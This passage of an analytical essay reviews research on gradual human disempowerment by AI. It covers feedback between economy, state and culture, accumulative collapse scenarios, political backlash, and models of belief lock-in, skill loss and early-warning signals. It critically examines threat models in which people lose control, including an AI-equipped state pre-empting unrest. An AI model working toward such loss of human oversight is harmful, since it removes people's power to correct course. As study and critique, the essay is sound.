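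The comparison with AI fails in several ways. Falling asset prices force investors to sell within days, but a firm that drops an AI tool does not force its competitors to drop theirs. The closest equivalent might be a rush to rehire scarce experts, in which each firm drives up the wages that the others must pay. Banks also publish how much they have borrowed, but nobody has a comparable figure for how well a country could manage without AI.

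The largest difference is that the model economy eventually recovers, even from a long slump, as the experts rebuild their wealth. Some human buffers might recover similarly, since scarce skills pay well and attract trainees. The paradox therefore gives no reason to expect a permanent loss of control, though it is a good reason not to treat a low accident rate as proof of safety. The paradox also depends on a shock, whereas people could lose influence without an economic crisis.

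### Why one part of society might fail to correct another

If AI weakened people's influence over the economy, they might use the state to win it back, and if the state stopped responding to them, they might use the press or public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that this would work.

The economy, culture and the state can influence one another in ways that help people or harm them. A government can use its power over companies to protect the public, but companies can also use their money to shape what governments do and what people believe. Tobacco companies did both for decades. If AI made one part of society less responsive to people, that part's influence could make the others less responsive too.

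Protecting people from AI harms in one area can also create risks in another. For example, people might ask the state to protect them from manipulative AI-generated media. Officials would then need more power over what citizens see and say, which would be dangerous if the state later stopped serving its citizens. Giving voters more direct power over the state would reduce that danger, but it would also leave the state more exposed to whatever AI-generated media had persuaded voters to want.

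Similar incentives operate throughout society. Companies that build AI have a reason to oppose rules that would reduce their profits. Governments want AI to keep up with their rivals. Some people who have close relationships with chatbots are trying to reduce the stigma against those relationships. These efforts all increase the role of AI even if nobody coordinates them, so we can't count on one part of society remaining unaffected enough to correct the rest.

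The argument depends mostly on this last claim. If influence between systems doesn't depend on human values, it can spread corrections as easily as damage. For example, many governments eventually taxed tobacco heavily and banned most advertising for it, despite the industry's money. To expect things to get worse overall, we need a reason to think the pressure to adopt AI will usually exceed the pressure to restrain it. Kulveit and colleagues give competition as the reason, which is plausible, but they don't estimate how strong either pressure is.

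Reinforcement can also level off. Suppose AI companies gain some political influence and use it to win rules that make them richer, and that wealth brings them additional influence equal to half the first gain. If each further round adds half as much as the one before, their total gain approaches twice the first. That might be a serious problem, but it isn't a permanent loss of everyone else's influence. Whether the process levels off depends on how much each round adds, which no study of a single firm or user measures.

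### Small harms that end in a collapse

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), describes a different way for small harms to combine. It contrasts the usual "decisive" account, in which a superintelligence causes a sudden catastrophe, with an "accumulative" hypothesis, in which many lesser disruptions gradually weaken society's resilience "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse". The trigger might be an event that a healthier society would have survived.

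She illustrates the hypothesis with a thought experiment set in 2040. AI-generated fakes have made it hard to know what to believe, and household devices are easy to hack. Governments watch everyone, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the world economy has split into rival blocs. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Financial markets collapse, people riot, and years of disinformation make it difficult to organise a response. Governments are too busy at home to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

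Kasirzadeh's account differs from gradual disempowerment in what people would notice. It eventually leads to an unmistakable disaster, whereas in the account by Kulveit and colleagues, an economy could be rich and orderly as people lost their influence over it. Both accounts allow for a long period in which no single harm looks very serious. Kasirzadeh's diagram even includes temporary recoveries while the system as a whole becomes more fragile.

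If she is right, recovering from each harm separately is not enough to show that society is safe. A hospital might recover from three cyberattacks in three years but have spent its reserves and lost its best technicians by the third. Or it might have learned from the first attack, installed backups, and hardly noticed the third. The hospital recovers three times in both cases, so we would need to know whether its reserves were growing or shrinking.

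Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. This is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread further than past ones did, but a weaker reason to expect it to be permanent. Most of the economic disruption from COVID-19 was temporary, and the international connections that spread the virus also helped to distribute vaccines. The thought experiment shows how a series of failures could be connected, but not how likely they are or why survivors could never rebuild.

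### Would people just let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that both accounts are implausible because they leave out how people would react. Jedlička says that the feedback in them takes "exclusively the form of positive feedback", which strengthens a change. They include little of the feedback that would slow the process, such as protests, strikes, new political movements and regulation, so people appear only as onlookers while their society heads towards disaster.

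History makes that hard to believe. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Many of the workers whom AI threatens today are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on the use of AI, and in 2026 some opponents of AI tried to sabotage it by corrupting its training data. Jedlička adds that people can respond before advanced AI arrives. If enough of them expect it to take away their jobs or freedom, they may elect governments that prevent it from arriving. He calls an upheaval caused by such anticipation a "social singularity".

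He also expects different countries to take different paths. The European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger protections for workers than the United States, while the Chinese government tightly controls companies. A country that kept people in important roles could help others recover, much as the US Merchant Marine Academy helped the Naval Academy bring back celestial navigation. But Kulveit and colleagues worry that such a country would become poorer and weaker than its rivals, so the most powerful economies might be those where people had the least influence.

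Jedlička exaggerates in saying that the two accounts contain only reinforcing feedback. Kasirzadeh describes citizens resisting surveillance, although in her example the government responds with more of it. She also says researchers need to find out when stabilising feedback could no longer contain a crisis. Kulveit and colleagues discuss strikes, boycotts, protests and regulation, and argue that AI could weaken them. Jedlička really disagrees with Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues about how strong the resistance would be and how long it would last. On that question, Jedlička is right that neither account discusses conflict much or quantifies it.

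The American congressional elections of November 2026 give him some support. Candidates of both parties campaigned on AI, citing job losses, children's use of chatbots, and higher utility bills that people blamed on data centres. The higher bills would cancel out of a comparison between AI users and non-users, because households pay them whether or not they use AI, but voters could object to them without waiting for a study.

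Campaigning on these harms doesn't necessarily reduce them, because a federal law has to pass both houses of Congress and normally needs the president's signature.

At least part of a stabilising loop exists, since people noticed harms and politicians competed for their votes. We don't yet know whether the loop is strong enough to affect gradual disempowerment. A law could protect children from chatbots very well and still do nothing to stop companies and ministries from replacing people with AI. Political pressure can also favour AI. Jedlička himself expects people whose livelihoods depend on AI to form a bloc that defends it, and that bloc would grow as more of the economy came to rely on AI.

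### Resistance needs leverage

A deeper reply to Jedlička is that protest and regulation work partly because those in power need other people as workers, soldiers and police. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state with advanced AI might predict unrest and shut it down before it had any effect. If so, the main force that could stop people from losing influence would weaken as they lost it.

People could lose the ability to object without any repression. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) suggests that governments which keep bypassing human judgement could lose the experts they would need to challenge an AI system's decisions. The mechanism is reasonable, since a parliament can't do much with its right to reject an AI-written budget if nobody on its staff can understand the budget. In Sahoo's simulation, safeguards delay the point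 of no return by 10 to 15 years but don't prevent it. That result reflects the simulation's assumptions, so it is not evidence about real governments.

Jedlička accepts part of this. He notes that the machine-breakers often had little lasting effect, that today's protests are too small to stop the spread of AI, and that a failed uprising can strengthen its targets. He also warns of survivorship bias, since the societies we can still study are the ones that corrected their mistakes in time.

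Like Ford's recovery, the backlash of 2026 happened while people were still needed. Ford's engineers were needed for their skill, and the voters for their taxes and cooperation as well as their votes. Neither case can show what would happen if people were no longer needed. It would be inconsistent to dismiss Ford's recovery for this reason and then treat the elections as proof that society will always correct itself.

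But political resistance, unlike rehiring engineers, can change the conditions people face later. Voters who still have leverage could use it to require human judges, soldiers and tax officials, or to spread the ownership of AI companies more widely. Kulveit and colleagues expect most limits on AI to be stopgaps, because the more a limit costs, the more companies will try to get round it. International agreements could reduce the cost to any one country. Early resistance would then matter even if it would fail later, as long as people used it to protect the leverage that later resistance depends on.

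## Models in which dependence becomes irreversible past a threshold

How long people can safely wait before limiting their reliance on AI depends partly on how that reliance grows. If it grows steadily, they can watch the harms increase and cut back when those harms become unacceptable. But some systems shift to a different stable state once some condition passes a threshold. If dependence on AI works this way, it could look harmless until shortly before it became very hard to undo.

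A marble on a tray with two dips and a ridge between them is another example of hysteresis. The marble starts in the left dip. If someone slowly tilts the tray a few degrees to the right, the marble shifts a little, and it shifts back when they level the tray. At 10 degrees, the left dip can no longer hold the marble, and it rolls over the ridge into the right one. It stays there if they reduce the tilt to 9 degrees or level the tray, and returns only if they tilt the tray 10 degrees to the left.

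Measurements of the marble's position at every tilt from 0 to 9 degrees would show only small, reversible shifts, and they would fit a tray with only one dip about as well. A knock could also send the marble over the ridge before the tilt reaches 10 degrees, and the closer the tilt is to 10 degrees, the smaller the knock needs to be.

Researchers have built models of this kind in which the tilt represents people's trust in AI or the AI's capability, and the marble's position represents what people believe or how skilled they are.

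### How people and an AI could count the same evidence twice

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, model a group of people who learn from an AI that also learns from them. Everyone is trying to estimate the same number, such as the effect of a medicine. In each round:

1. Each person makes a new measurement, with some random error, and averages it with their own earlier ones.
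2. The AI collects everyone's current beliefs and combines them, giving more weight to the more confident ones.
3. Each person combines their own average with the AI's belief, and becomes more confident as a result.

People mistakenly treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it already includes what they told the AI earlier. When they report their new, more confident beliefs, the AI mistakenly treats those as independent evidence too.

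Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives to each person's stated confidence, and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's. A weight of 1 means taking the other's confidence at face value, and a weight of 0.1 means counting only a tenth of it. With one AI and *N* − 1 people, the outcome depends on

(*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂.

If this is below 1, everyone's combined belief approaches the truth. If it is above 1, their combined beliefs are certain to settle on something false. (The formula printed in the theorem refers to the average of a person's own measurements, but that average always approaches the truth. The proof concerns the combined belief.)

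Suppose there are 100 people and both weights are 0.09. If everyone's confidence rises by one unit, the AI's rises by 100 × 0.09 = 9 units. When people hear back from the AI, their own confidence rises by 9 × 0.09 = 0.81 units. In the next two rounds the increase shrinks to 0.66 and then 0.53, so the feedback fades and new measurements keep their importance.

With weights of 0.11, one unit comes back as 1.21, then 1.46, then 1.77, and reaches 45 after 20 trips. Real evidence accumulates only at a steady rate, so the echo soon outweighs it, and people become ever more certain of what they believed early on. The two groups would be hard to tell apart in the first few rounds, because people in both agree more and grow more confident, as they would if they were learning from good evidence.

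People can settle on a falsehood that is still close to the truth, however. If we work through the equations with weights of 0.11, the final belief is close to an average of what 100 people measured in roughly the first 20 rounds. It would typically miss the truth by only 2 or 3% of the error in a single measurement. The greater danger is that later evidence has almost no effect, so people would hardly adjust if the early measurements had all shared a bias or if the truth later changed.

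The lock-in also lasts only while trust stays high. If both weights fell from 0.11 to 0.09, the accumulated echo would shrink by 19% on each trip, and after several dozen trips new evidence would matter again. So this model has a threshold but no lasting hysteresis, although Qiu and colleagues define lock-in as irreversible. The lock-in would be permanent only if something kept trust high. People who are certain of their views and hear the AI agree may well see no reason to trust it less, but the model doesn't include that effect.

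Qiu and colleagues consider the condition for lock-in fairly weak, since with 100 people both weights only have to exceed 0.1. They acknowledge that people tend to give each voice less weight in a larger group. If the AI gave each of 100 people a weight of 1/100, the product would equal λ₂. However large the group, people would then cross the threshold only if they trusted the AI's confidence more than their own. Fact-checking and anything the AI learned from sources other than people would also work against lock-in.

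### Simulated people and real conversations

Qiu and colleagues tested the idea with opinions instead of numbers. They had 100 copies of GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, play people with views on a topic from an online debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for the young. Another copy played an authority that read the group's views and passed one back. Over 200 rounds, the group's views on each of the four topics tested clustered near one extreme, at around 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

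The instructions may have caused some of this. Qiu and colleagues told the simulated people to take an unambiguous stance and not to call the issue complex. They also told the authority to pick one of the existing views, which ruled out a compromise.

AI models may also be poor stand-ins for people here. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) adapted a well-known experiment in which people chose among 48 unfamiliar songs, and some could see how often others had downloaded each one. When copies of an AI model could see one another's recommendations, their choices moved on average four to nine times as far from their independent judgements as people's had. In 15 of the 16 human groups, popularity later drifted back towards the songs that people liked when choosing alone. In the AI groups, this happened much less reliably.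 The comparison is rough because the people heard the songs and the AI models read lyrics, but it gives some reason to doubt that real people would converge as the simulated ones did.

In another simulation, reported in *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), an AI instructed to be neutral moved extreme views in group discussions towards a more balanced position.

Qiu and colleagues also looked for the feedback loop in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT through another website over about a year. They used AI to list the concepts in each conversation and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on nearby branches. Their main measure of diversity runs from 0, if all the concepts in users' messages are identical, to 1, if they are all unrelated. They focused on the 2.5% of concepts most closely tied to morality, politics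 or religion.

They reasoned that if the loop exists, diversity should fall over time, and should start to fall faster whenever OpenAI replaces a version of the model with one trained on newer human data. So they tested whether the trend changed suddenly on the dates when the website switched versions.

Over the year, the diversity of these value-laden concepts fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three testable version changes. But the last GPT-3.5 update had no statistically significant effect on four of the five other measures.

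They then followed the most active 1% of users, controlling for user, date, language and several other factors. Diversity was lower after updates on all six measures, but the difference was statistically significant on only two. On those two, each update was associated with a small drop, about a seventh of a standard deviation of the variation that the analysis could not explain. The drop on the main measure was also small, at about an eighth (*p* = 0.07).

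People may also have changed how they used ChatGPT for other reasons. If a new version is better at certain jobs, people may use it for those jobs more often, which would narrow the range of concepts without changing anyone's beliefs. Another event around the same time could explain the change, and this is hard to rule out with only three dates. It is also unclear from the data whether the new versions had learned from users' beliefs in the way the hypothesis requires.

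The measure also fits the hypothesis only loosely, because the range of subjects people discuss can narrow while the range of their opinions stays the same or widens. Two people who use ChatGPT to argue opposite sides of the abortion debate, for example, will mention many of the same concepts. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say they don't know why the drops occurred. They suggest that AI companies could run randomised experiments on their own chatbots, or that outside researchers could use a browser extension to alter a chatbot's answers.

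### Whether opinions and language are converging

Later research has examined separate parts of the loop, including how varied the AI's own output is. In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) compared essays people wrote for 195 *New York Times* debates with essays by five leading AI models on the same questions. Within a debate, 65.3% of the people's main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'. When asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models recommended maintaining basic hygiene but not pursuing total sterility. The human writers also discussed religious purification and the futility of trying to control life's messiness.

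Asking for varied essays helped, but a typical model still produced only about half of the arguments that people had made. The newspaper had invited its writers, presumably to get a range of views, so the gap between AI and the general public may be smaller. Developers may also be able to widen the range of arguments that models produce. *Narrowing the Horizon* (Peter, Simperl and Devlin, 2026) found that specialised models can help preserve more proposed climate solutions.

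Uniform AI essays matter more if people present them as their own. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults gave their views on political questions, and an AI turned each view into a paragraph. The researchers asked participants to edit the paragraphs until they reflected their opinions, but participants changed only 23% of them, mostly very slightly. In an experiment described in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), people wrote about whether money buys happiness. The share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher among people who relied heavily on AI than among those without AI.

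Neither result shows that the writers changed their minds. But public debate could become more uniform even if private opinion did not, and training an AI on that debate would then count some of the AI's own output as evidence of what people think. This would be a version of the double counting that Qiu and colleagues describe.

People do not seem unusually easy for an AI to influence within a conversation. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (Blevins, 2026) used WildChat to measure how much each side picks up the other's words. Users adapted to ChatGPT about as much as people adapt to one another. ChatGPT adapted to users about twice as much as they adapted to it in small words such as pronouns and prepositions, and three times as much in nouns.

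An AI that mirrors its users may be less likely to pull them all towards the same style, but it could still reinforce what each already thinks. For one person and one AI, though, Qiu and colleagues' formula reduces to λ₁ × λ₂, so lock-in would require at least one of them to trust the other more than itself.

Vocabulary is the clearest evidence that people pick up habits from AI. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reviews research on about 740,000 hours of podcasts and 360,000 academic talks, in which the use of words that ChatGPT overuses, such as "delve" and "meticulous", rose abruptly after its release. *When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which people went on using a word after an AI had used it with them. The paper adds that this does not show convergence across a population, because people who pick up a new word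 may keep their old ones.

AI-associated changes in word use are widespread but so far limited. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) found similarities between languages that are consistent with pressure towards uniformity. Yet *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) found that only 796 of 14,484 words in scientific papers surged after 2022. Another 71 rose and then dropped, so some of these changes have already reversed.

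### A model in which skill collapses

People can change their vocabulary without becoming dependent on anything. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, model dependence more directly. In their model, *H* is people's skill, from 0 to 1, *D* is the share of tasks they delegate, and *K* is the AI's capability on the same scale as skill. (Sienicki and Sienicki used *H* for something else, people's influence.) Two equations describe how skill and delegation change over time:

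d*H*/d*t* = α(*H* + ε)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − β*HD*

d*D*/d*t* = γ(*K* − *H*)(1 − *D*)*D* + δ*D*(1 − *D*)*D̄*

In the skill equation, people learn only from the tasks they do themselves, which is why the equation includes (1 − *D*). They learn faster if they already have some skill and slow down as they near mastery. The constant ε, set at 0.01, lets them learn a little even when they have no skill. The last term represents forgetting, which increases with delegation.

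In the delegation equation, people delegate more when the AI is better than they are, that is, when *K* − *H* is positive. They also delegate more when *D̄*, the average delegation across the population, is higher. The parameters α, β, γ and δ set the strength of learning, forgetting, the response to the AI's advantage, and social pressure, respectively.

With the paper's standard rates (α = 0.05 and β = 0.03), someone with a skill of 0.8 keeps improving as long as they delegate less than about 25% of their tasks. If they start by delegating 10% and the AI is slightly better than they are, their skill and their delegation both rise at first. Their skill starts to fall only after delegation has grown further, so an early test would find no harm.

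Park and colleagues simulated 100 people over 200 time steps, and ran the simulation 50 times for each level of AI capability. The people began with a skill of about 0.8 and delegated about 10% of their tasks. The AI was unavailable 5% of the time.

| AI capability (*K*) | Average skill at the end |
|---|---|
| Below 0.80 | Above 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 0.59 |
| 0.90 | 0.16 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 |

A modest improvement in the AI, from just under 0.80 to 0.90, therefore eliminates most of people's skill. The name "enrichment paradox" comes from ecology, where more food for prey can destabilise both prey and predator populations.

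In the simulation, requiring people to practise helps, but less than the headline figure of 92% more skill suggests. With AI capability at 0.90, people who must do 20% of tasks without AI end up with a skill level of 0.31 instead of 0.16. They would have to do 40% of tasks without AI to keep just over half of full skill.

### Where the trap comes from

The most serious problem with the model is that its assumptions guarantee the possibility of irreversible dependence. Having no skill and delegating everything is a stable state at any level of AI capability. Even if the AI's capability fell to zero, the social pressure term would keep people delegating everything to it because everyone else was doing so. By contrast, Ford's managers brought engineers back after noticing that their tools were failing.

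Park and colleagues attribute the irreversibility mainly to slow relearning. They estimate that a society that had delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover, but their equations don't support this. They say people with no skill would need about 2,000 time steps without AI to reach a skill of 0.5, but solving their skill equation gives about 92 steps. Elsewhere they give recovery times of 28 to 78 steps.

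By the same equation, people who delegated everything would take about 150 steps to fall from full skill to 0.01. If the AI then disappeared, they could go from zero back to 0.95 in about the same time. They stay unskilled only because they never stop delegating, and this result depends on strong assumptions about their willingness to stop.

The relearning assumption is also pessimistic. In the model, someone with no skill learns about 25 times more slowly than someone with a skill of 0.5, as if there were no teachers, manuals or skilled people abroad. This might be realistic if a skill had died out everywhere, but it poorly describes a junior engineer at a firm that still employs veterans.

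The AI capability threshold of 0.85 depends heavily on people's initial skill and how much they delegate at first. In a version of the model without random variation, people who began with a skill of 0.95 and delegated 2% of their tasks kept almost all their skill until AI capability got close to 1. Park and colleagues attribute the lower threshold in their simulation to random variation, which can push people into lasting dependence at a lower AI capability. But the simulated people also began with a skill of only 0.8, so an AI at 0.85 was already better than they were, which gave them a reason to delegate more from the start.

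People might use the time they save to get better at something else. Park and colleagues tested this by extending the model to two skills. They found that total skill can rise slightly if AI is good at only one of them, but both skills collapse once AI is good at both. This result depends on the same assumptions, and the extension leaves out any new skills people might develop.

### How little data the threshold rests on

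Park and colleagues fitted the skill equation to maths scores from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, in 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. The equation accounted for 94.6% of the variation with three adjustable numbers, while separate straight lines for each country accounted for 98.1% with 30.

This fit is respectable, but it is not evidence of a threshold in dependence on AI. Park and colleagues used internet adoption to represent delegation, and ChatGPT appeared only at the very end of the period. Scores may also have fallen because of the pandemic or changes to the curriculum, and they accept that they can't establish the cause. They also took delegation from the data instead of letting it respond to skill, which removes the feedback loop that produces the threshold. The fit would therefore be no worse if there were no threshold.

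They also estimated forgetting rates from four earlier studies, including the Polish colonoscopy study and the Turkish school experiment. Each study supplied one data point, a decline over one period, and they chose the rate that reproduced it. The match was guaranteed because some rate will fit any single decline. For airline pilots, they treated the finding that 38% failed a test as a 38% loss of skill, but the share of pilots who failed doesn't measure how much skill they lost.

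Park and colleagues estimated *K* for real systems by dividing AI scores on four tests of knowledge, coding, medicine and law by the scores of human experts. GPT-4 averaged 0.86 in March 2023, just above the threshold, and GPT-4.1 reached 0.96 in April 2025. In the simulation, an AI with a *K* of 0.95 leaves people with almost no skill. Nobody has found a loss nearly that large among doctors, lawyers or programmers.

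This doesn't quite refute the model. Park and colleagues point out that test scores may overstate what AI can do in practice, and Epoch AI's trials of real work support this. The time steps have no fixed length, so a collapse could be under way but slow. But if we can't convert test scores into *K* or time steps into years, we can't tell whether we will reach the threshold in ten years or passed it three years ago. Park and colleagues call the threshold "a model-derived hypothesis rather than an established empirical fact".

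### A similar trap without peer pressure

A trap can also arise without the social pressure that makes Park and colleagues' model hard to believe. In *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, Huang and Vishnoi (2026) assume that people delegate more when AI outperforms them and less when it does worse. They also assume that skill grows with practice and fades without it.

If people always delegate the same share of their tasks, their skill can settle at only one level. If they adjust the share according to results, there are two stable outcomes, one with full skill and no delegation and the other with no skill and full delegation. Which one they reach depends on where they start.

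Suppose a person and an AI both have a skill of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the model's standard settings, the person ends up fully skilled if they start by delegating less than a third of their tasks, and loses all skill if they start by delegating more. If both have a skill of 0.8, the threshold is 11%. A person with a skill of 0.8 could start by delegating 30% of their tasks to an AI with a skill of 0.5 and still keep their skill. In the model, a better AI therefore puts a person's skill at greater risk, even though it gives better results at first and takes longer to leave them worse off than they would have been without it.

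People in this model behave more sensibly than those in the simulation by Park and colleagues. They delegate because the AI really does better work, so they see no failure that would make them stop. This is closer to the situation that worries Kulveit and colleagues, where delegation succeeds by the standards of the people who choose it.

Huang and Vishnoi found the same two outcomes in several variations of the model, including one in which people learn from AI as they delegate. But they describe the model as qualitative and did not calibrate it to real behaviour. Here too, the loss persists only because people keep delegating, so if the AI disappeared, people who had any skill left would eventually regain all of it.

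### Feedback without a threshold

Feedback between people and AI doesn't have to produce a tipping point. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) models writers who each have a preferred style but partly adopt the style of a shared AI. The developer may also retrain the AI on what these writers produce.

If every writer gives equal weight to their own preference and the AI's style, the differences between them gradually shrink by half and then stop. Retraining the AI changes the style they share but does not bring the writers closer together. If each writer has an AI trained only on their own work, the differences do not shrink. Small changes in the pressure to conform have small effects, and if the pressure went away, the old differences would return.

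That reassuring result also depends on the assumption that the writers' preferences never change. Thejaswi and colleagues' assumption makes a return possible, much as Park and colleagues' assumptions create a trap. If people who had grown up with AI came to prefer its style, they might have no earlier preference to return to.

Models with and without a threshold can therefore look much the same at first, with more use of AI, better results, and small losses that people could still reverse. This supports the part of the argument about field evidence that says a long record of mild harm is compatible with a later collapse, even if the same feedback has been operating all along. Such a record is also compatible with harm that levels off, so the models give us no reason to expect a collapse or to assign one any particular probability.

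These models also describe beliefs, skills and writing styles, not political or economic influence. A population could lose a skill and keep control of its government, as happened when most people stopped growing their own food. To apply these models to gradual disempowerment, someone would have to show that losing skills or independent judgement also removes people's power to change course.

The models give a reason to measure how people respond when their own work becomes worse than the AI's. In the models with a trap, people then delegate more, practise less and fall further behind. A firm that gave some of the work back to its staff even though they had fallen behind the AI would be a more informative case than Ford.

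## Whether slower recovery can give early warning

In the models with a trap, the size of people's early losses is a poor guide to how close they are to the trap. How quickly they recover from small setbacks might be a better one. Suppose two hospitals switch off an AI tool for two months every year, and each time their doctors initially find a fifth fewer growths. At one hospital, the doctors always take a week to get back to normal. At the other, they took one week in the first year, two in the second and five in the third. The second hospital is becoming less able to cope without the tool, even though its initial drop is the same every year.

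### Why recovery slows near a threshold

When the tray from the earlier example is level, a lightly tapped marble rolls straight back to the bottom of its dip. As the tilt approaches 10 degrees, the dip gets shallower, so less force pulls the marble back and it takes longer to settle. This effect is called critical slowing down. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009), a review of the subject, explains that this slowing occurs in any continuous model approaching this kind of threshold, and typically starts far from it. The tap can be tiny, so the test need not risk sending the marble over the ridge.

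Researchers often can't tap a system themselves, but they can watch how it responds to the knocks it gets anyway. They look for three signs:

- The system takes longer to return to normal after a disturbance.
- Successive measurements resemble each other more, because less of each deviation has faded by the time of the next one.
- The measurements vary more, because new disturbances arrive before the effects of old ones have gone.

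The last two signs follow from a simple formula. Suppose a share *a* of any deviation from normal remains at the next measurement, when a new random shock is added. If the shocks have variance σ², the measurements have variance

σ² / (1 − *a*²).

If half of each deviation remains by the next measurement, the variance of the measurements is 1.3 times that of the shocks. If 90% remains, it is 5.3 times, and the typical swing is about twice as wide as in the first case, although the shocks are no larger.

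Dai, Vorselen and colleagues demonstrated this with yeast in *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point* (2012). Yeast cells break down sugar outside their bodies and share the products, so a dense population can sustain itself where a sparse one dies out. Every day, the researchers moved a small fraction of each population into fresh food and discarded the rest. When they moved one part in 750, populations that started dense enough survived. When they moved much less than one part in 1,600, every population collapsed.

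They then tracked at least 46 populations at each setting for five days. Deviations in density typically lasted less than two days far from the threshold but more than a week close to it. The standard deviation of the density also more than doubled near the threshold. In a separate test, they added salt to the food for one day. Populations that were losing fewer cells to the daily dilution recovered, while those losing more died out.

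Some evidence also comes from outside the laboratory. In *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011), researchers added predators to a lake over three years and compared it with a neighbouring lake. Warning signs appeared more than a year before the food web finished changing.

Both experiments had advantages that are hard to reproduce for AI. Dai and colleagues had dozens of copies of each population, and knew where the threshold was because they had watched other populations cross it. The lake experiment had a neighbouring lake for comparison. Researchers studying AI's effects on a country have no copies of it, and no similar country unaffected by AI to compare it with.

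### How much warning the skill model would give

The equations for skill and delegation by Park and colleagues show how late a warning might come. *K* is again the AI's capability, *D* the share of tasks people delegate, and γ the strength of their response to the AI's advantage. When people have nearly full skill and delegate very little, the delegation equation reduces to

d*D*/d*t* ≈ −γ(1 − *K*)*D*.

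Social pressure has a negligible effect here because it depends on *D*², which is tiny. A small rise in delegation, perhaps after a busy week, therefore fades exponentially. It shrinks to about 37% of its original size after a time of 1/(γ(1 − *K*)), which gets longer as the AI improves.

| AI capability (*K*) | Recovery time, in units of 1/γ | Recovery time in the model's time steps (γ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
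| 0.50 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.85 | 6.7 | 13 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 200 |

In the noisy simulation, skill collapses at a *K* of around 0.85. Recovery there takes over three times as long as at 0.50, so a patient observer with good data might notice the slowdown. But most of the slowdown comes after the collapse, too late to serve as a warning. Between 0.80 and 0.85, where average skill falls steeply, recovery time rises only from 5 units to 6.7.

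Even this is optimistic, because the formula applies to people with nearly full skill. The simulated people began with less skill than an AI at 0.85, so any extra delegation would tend to grow rather than fade.

Park and colleagues suggest watching for slower recovery in measures of skill, but in their own equations the slowing appears in people's return to doing the work themselves. A small dip in skill near full skill fades in about 20 time steps however capable the AI is, because that recovery depends only on how fast people learn. An employer would therefore do better to check how long staff take to reclaim tasks that they handed over during a busy period.

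In *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013) found a related problem in ecological models, where the most commonly used warning signals can fail to appear before a collapse. They conclude that predicting a collapse correctly requires detailed knowledge of the system's mathematics, which people often get only afterward.

### Missed warnings and false alarms

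A sudden shock can push a system over a threshold it was not approaching, and so can a fast, permanent change in outside conditions. Scheffer and colleagues note that the system's recovery does not have time to slow beforehand in either case.

New AI models could be changes of this kind. Park and colleagues estimate that *K* rose from 0.57 with GPT-3.5 to 0.86 with GPT-4. According to the formula, the recovery time would have tripled, from 2.3 units to 7.1, and there was no model in between that could have shown the slowing. A firm that tested its staff once a year could find nothing unusual in one test and be past the threshold by the next.

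Short records are another obstacle. *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, a study of a major ocean current, calculates that at one stage of the approach to collapse, it would take 50 years of data to detect the rise in variance and about 75 to detect the rise in correlation. Chatbot users change much faster than an ocean, so researchers may not need decades of data about them, but ChatGPT is only four years old. If a firm needs five years to train an engineer, its records since ChatGPT's release can't yet include a complete recovery that involved training new engineers from scratch.

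More sensitive tests give earlier warnings but also more false alarms. In the experiments reported in *Including trait-based early warning signals helps predict population collapse*, a loose threshold gave warnings up to 16 days ahead, but with a false-positive rate above 50%. A stricter threshold cut that rate to about 10% and detected up to 65% of real collapses.

Even the stricter test could produce mostly false alarms if real cases are rare. Suppose a government monitored 100 professions, of which 5 were approaching a threshold. If the test performed equally well on professions, it would correctly flag about 3 of those 5 and wrongly flag about 10 of the other 95, so about three quarters of the alarms would be false.

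The historical evidence for warning signals may also look stronger than it is. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) compares this problem to a mistake in a California criminal trial. The prosecutor argued that an innocent person was very unlikely to match a detailed description. But that doesn't make a person who matched very unlikely to be innocent, since several people might have matched.

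Researchers make a similar mistake if they pick out past collapses, find warning signs before them, and conclude that the signs predict collapse. Some systems cross a threshold because of an unusual run of bad luck, which can itself look like a warning sign. In *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013), Boettiger and Hastings add that any unusually large deviation can mislead in this way, even if the system later returns to normal.

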